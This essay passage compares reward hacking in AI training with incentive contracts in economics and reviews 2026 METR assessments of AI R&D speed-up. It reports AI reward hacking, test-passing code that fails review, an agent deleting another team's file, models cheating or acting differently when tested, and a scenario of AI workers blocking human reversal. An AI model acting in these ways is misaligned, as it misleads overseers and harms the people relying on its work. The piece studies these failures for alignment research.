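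A hackable measure can still work well. By Baker's measure of distortion, the crude measure (1, 1) secured 98 percent of the ideal surplus in the example with true weights of (3, 4). Yet a worker who moves from 3.5 units of each action to 7.5 of the first and none of the second raises the measure from 7 to 7.5 and lowers the value from 24.5 to 22.5. Under that example's pay rule, the worker has no reason to do this, because it would take much more effort for a small gain. Skalse and colleagues prove that a harmful change exists, but their proof doesn't show whether training will find it.

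Laidlaw and colleagues propose a less strict definition in *Correlated Proxies* (2024). It requires the proxy to correlate with the true reward in the behaviour of some reference model, such as the one training starts from. As *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) restates it, such a proxy is hackable only if the behaviour that scores highest on it earns less true reward than the reference model's.

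This is closer to what a developer wants to know, but somebody still has to choose a stand-in for the true reward. If HealthBench is the stand-in, then in the spirit of this definition, training the medical model with a weak grader did not hack the reward, because the model's score rose and then fell only part of the way back. But the panel that rated answers without a rubric judged the trained model worse than the original.

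Adding to the reward can also do harm. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) examines rewards that give a little credit for reaching a useful intermediate point as well as for reaching the goal. Suppose reaching the goal earns 100 points but takes up 50 steps before the agent can try again, an average of 2 points a step. If the designer also gives the agent 5 points for every step it spends at the place from which it can reach the goal, the agent scores highest by staying there and never finishing. Partial credit for a research report carries a similar risk if a model can earn most of it by running experiments that answer no question.

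### Contracts with gaps

Employers face the same difficulty, and they seldom solve it by writing everything down. Economists call a contract incomplete if it doesn't specify what should happen in every possible situation. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018), by Dylan Hadfield-Menell and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield, compares a reward function to such a contract.

Contracts and AI objectives have gaps for similar reasons. People who draft contracts make mistakes, courts struggle to enforce some terms, and thinking through every possibility takes too much effort. According to Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, designers of AI systems also make errors, cannot measure some of what they value, and face high engineering costs. The coding benchmarks illustrate all three problems. Some of SWE-Bench Pro's tests required details that nobody had asked for, tests could not measure whether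 a colleague would understand the code, and each FrontierCode task took more than 40 hours to write.

Incomplete contracts work fairly well among people because law, custom and common sense supply the missing terms. Hadfield-Menell and Hadfield want researchers to build AI systems that can fill gaps from the same sources. An agent in Gray Swan's tests failed to fill such a gap when it deleted another team's file to free up storage space, whereas a new employee given the same instruction would probably have asked whose file it was.

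### What employers do instead, and what developers can copy

An employer who can't measure quality can pay a fixed wage. Developers can similarly weaken a reward by ending training early or tightening the KL penalty. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists several works that propose limiting how hard a system optimises. Such limits reduce the damage, and on Gao and colleagues' curve, modest optimisation already achieves most of the gain.

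But a fixed wage works because the analyst is willing to put in 10 good hours without a bonus. Without a reward, a model has only what it learned earlier, so removing the reward may mean losing a large improvement. In Gunjal and colleagues' comparison, training on rubrics did far better than imitating expert answers. A developer who wants most of that gain without the later decline needs a trustworthy grader to determine when to stop training.

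Employers also ask supervisors to judge work that the formula doesn't measure. *Subjective Performance Measures in Optimal Incentive Contracts* (Baker, Gibbons and Murphy, 1994) studies firms that reward staff partly on an objective measure, under an enforceable contract, and partly on a subjective one, under an informal promise. The subjective part reduces the distortion that the objective measure causes. However, a firm can save money by claiming that good work was poor, so workers will believe the promise only if the firm would lose more by breaking it than by paying.

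Suppose a subjective bonus costs a firm 20, and if the firm breaks its promise to pay, it must rely on an objective formula alone from then on. If relying on the formula alone would cost the firm 6 a year, and it values a permanent annual loss at five times the yearly amount, breaking the promise saves 20 but loses 30, so the firm pays. If a better objective measure reduces the annual loss to 3, breaking the promise loses only 15, so nobody trusts the promise. A very good formula can therefore destroy a valuable informal arrangement. Baker and colleagues show that a better formula can also have the opposite effect. When it makes the continuing relationship more valuable, the firm has more to lose by breaking its promise and can put more weight on subjective judgement.

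This problem of trust has no close counterpart in AI training, because the procedure applies whatever score the grader gives and the model cannot quit over an unfair one. But subjective judgement has other problems there. A supervisor may know a worker for years, learn how last year's decisions turned out and change their mind about what matters, while a rater just compares two answers and moves on. Once developers fit a reward model to the raters' choices, the judgement becomes a fixed formula that a chatbot can learn to exploit.

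Human judgement seems to work better as a check outside training. METR (2025) ran an AI agent on a small set of real software tasks and found that its code often passed every test but very rarely passed manual review. OpenAI's testers felt that something was off about GPT-4o even though the company's measurements looked good. But if developers keep retraining a model until the reviewers approve, the reviewers' approval gradually becomes another target.

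Professional norms fill more of the gaps. Nurses and engineers learn standards that no contract mentions, and a model absorbs something similar from human writing and examples of good conduct. Later rewards can weaken those standards. Late in its training, whether OpenAI's o3 kept a promise depended largely on what it had learned about its grader, which is closer to obeying an inspector than to having a norm. Bad norms spread too. Vaid found that agents copied a teammate who had got away with cheating. Still, the newest models from OpenAI and Anthropic cheat in only a few percent of Gray Swan's runs, so developers can evidently instil or enforce better habits than many now do.

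A long relationship lets an employer see how the work turned out and adjust the job. The counterpart in AI training is to revise the reward between rounds, as Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell recommend. This helps, although Gao and colleagues calculate that each extra round adds less than the one before. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell also note that the robot must not hinder the person's ability to change its reward.

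Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher who helped develop training from human preferences, described an extreme case on the podcast AXRP (2021). In it, people hand over the world's work to 100 billion AI employees. If the arrangement goes wrong, people have no other workforce to turn to, and the AI employees could stop them from reversing it. Christiano conceded that "employee" might be a strange or politically loaded metaphor, but his point was that people would have created a collective system much more powerful than themselves.

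### Where models and employees differ

The employees Holmström and Milgrom describe may enjoy their work and do some of it well without extra pay. Training gives a model no comparable reason to preserve an attribute that the score doesn't measure. Any care the model shows comes from earlier training, and further training may erode it. A model also makes far more attempts than a person, so it is more likely to find an obscure loophole. Wang and colleagues' model eventually learned to earn a bonus by praising its own health answers, which most employees would never think to try.

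AI developers can run experiments and undo mistakes in ways no employer can. Mahmoud and colleagues could train the same model twice, with a different grader each time, and compare the results. In contrast, more than 20 years after Australia changed its funding formula, nobody can say what its universities would have published without the change. Developers can also collect 16 attempts at one task, plant a known bias to test whether their monitors detect it, or give two copies of a model opposite beliefs about the grader. If a reward turns out badly, they can go back to an earlier version of the model, whereas staff will remember a bad bonus scheme even after their employer withdraws it.

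These advantages probably make a bad reward easier to detect in AI training than in a company, at least when someone can recognise good work on seeing it. They help much less when nobody can, because a grader who consistently prefers the wrong samples gains little from having a thousand of them. A capable model may also behave differently if it detects that it is being tested.

### Will easily measured goals pull ahead?

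Christiano's *What failure looks like* (2019) applies the problem to society as a whole. Organisations already find it easier to pursue what they can measure, such as the number of reported crimes, than what they want, such as safety. Machine learning widens the gap because it works by trying things and keeping whatever scores well. As AI systems take over more decisions, they optimise measurable goals far past the point where those goals track what people want. For example, reported crime might keep falling because victims find it harder to report.

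The argument depends on AI improving faster at measurable goals than at other goals. Suppose its ability doubles every four months on measurable goals and every eight months on the rest. After two years, the first would have grown 64-fold and the second 8-fold. Even with steady progress on judgement, people would then be relying on systems that are much better at raising a score than at telling whether the score still measures what it was meant to.

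One reply is that companies and governments have long pursued crude proxies, and people have usually noticed the damage and corrected it. AT&T stopped counting complaints once it saw that only extremely unhappy customers complained. OpenAI began withdrawing the flattering version of GPT-4o within days. But the people affected could see both of those faults, whereas the software company could not have learned from its count that review was getting worse. People also need time to make corrections, and they may not have enough with a faster system.

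Another reply is that hard-to-measure abilities may improve along with the rest, since developers can train models on human judgement and some skills transfer between kinds of task. Rubric training modestly supports this, because it raised scores on science questions with known answers as well as on the rubrics. Other critics find Christiano's picture too optimistic, arguing that almost any simple goal, pursued by a powerful enough system, ends in catastrophe rather than gradual drift. For example, a system told to minimise crime might do best by controlling what people can think.

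### METR's findings at Anthropic

METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) provides the best recent evidence on the speed of measurable progress. Over 11 weeks, METR's staff interviewed about 15 employees and examined employee surveys, benchmark scores for released and unreleased models, and data on computing power and staffing. Most of the team concluded that Anthropic was improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

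*Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) explains that the estimate rests partly on a composite of many benchmarks. In METR's main analysis, Anthropic's scores on this composite rose at 1.9 times their earlier rate after October 2025. Different assumptions about task difficulty give figures from 1.1 to 2.9, and most of those assumptions fit the data about equally well. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) adds that the figure falls to 1.4 when METR includes models from other companies. METR also saw private evidence, and it would not have been surprised by a true figure of 1.3 or 3.

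METR is confident that faster growth in computing power does not explain the acceleration, and it tentatively attributes about 80 percent of it to help from AI. Mowshowitz (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, takes the report as a sign that AI could be less than a year from fully driving its own improvement. In informal polls, Anthropic's staff said the best internal model made them, on average, about 12 times faster at their own work. The gap between 12 and 2 resembles the gap between lines of code and finished software, because a researcher can set up ten experiments in the time one used to take and still learn nothing useful.

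The finding fits the half of Christiano's argument that concerns measurable tasks, but testing the other half requires evidence on tasks where success is hard to check. METR published some of that evidence two weeks later. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) added longer and more open-ended tasks to METR's usual set. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models were still improving exponentially on some capabilities but remained weaker at tasks that call for judgement, such as scoring philosophical arguments, which they did less well than people.

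AI models also perform worse on work inside AI companies than benchmarks suggest. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) compared the length of task that models should complete 80 percent of the time, based on extrapolation from benchmarks, with the length they managed in practice. The extrapolated length was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's, and the gap was growing. Real tasks may be harder for several reasons at once, including unclear instructions and missing context, so being hard to measure is only one possible cause of the gap.

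### When the work is safety research

Some safety research is well specified. Researchers can ask an AI agent to find a planted bias, lower a cheating rate or write a rubric that rejects a known bad answer, and then check whether it succeeded. They can't check answers to other questions this way, such as which failures to look for or whether a test would expose a model that behaves well only when watched. If Christiano is right, AI will speed up the checkable research more than the rest. It will also speed up the development of more capable models, so researchers will face the harder questions sooner.

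Kinniment and colleagues tested one of these harder tasks by asking models to design new evaluations of AI, which METR's researchers then scored. The researchers considered none of the designs useful, but METR rated newer models such as Claude Opus 5.5 "borderline above the bar", compared with "clearly below the bar" a year earlier. Models' judgement is therefore improving, though the progress takes longer to become visible. METR needed its own experts to see it, and METR's Matt Putz expects trends on such tasks to remain hard to establish.

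Counting safety results would be a poor substitute for that expertise. If Højmark and colleagues had reported only half of their results on o3, the report would have been accurate but misleading, because it would have suggested growing honesty. They avoided this because they thought to test a second condition. An AI system rewarded for producing favourable safety figures would have no incentive to do the same.

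Safety reports are knowledge work that outsiders struggle to judge. In August 2026 Anthropic said publicly that AI had made its research significantly faster, "but not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa reports that in the private version, Anthropic put its central estimate just below 2 and called a figure above 2 plausible. METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's leading indicators and suggested that "roughly two" would have told readers more. METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the catastrophic risks from Anthropic's models in mid-July were low, but said those models might already have crossed the company's early-warning threshold.

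METR could correct the impression because Anthropic had given it access to private data. But in METR's own assessment, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help competitors. As METR acknowledged, readers therefore had to rely on its judgement "much more than would be ideal".
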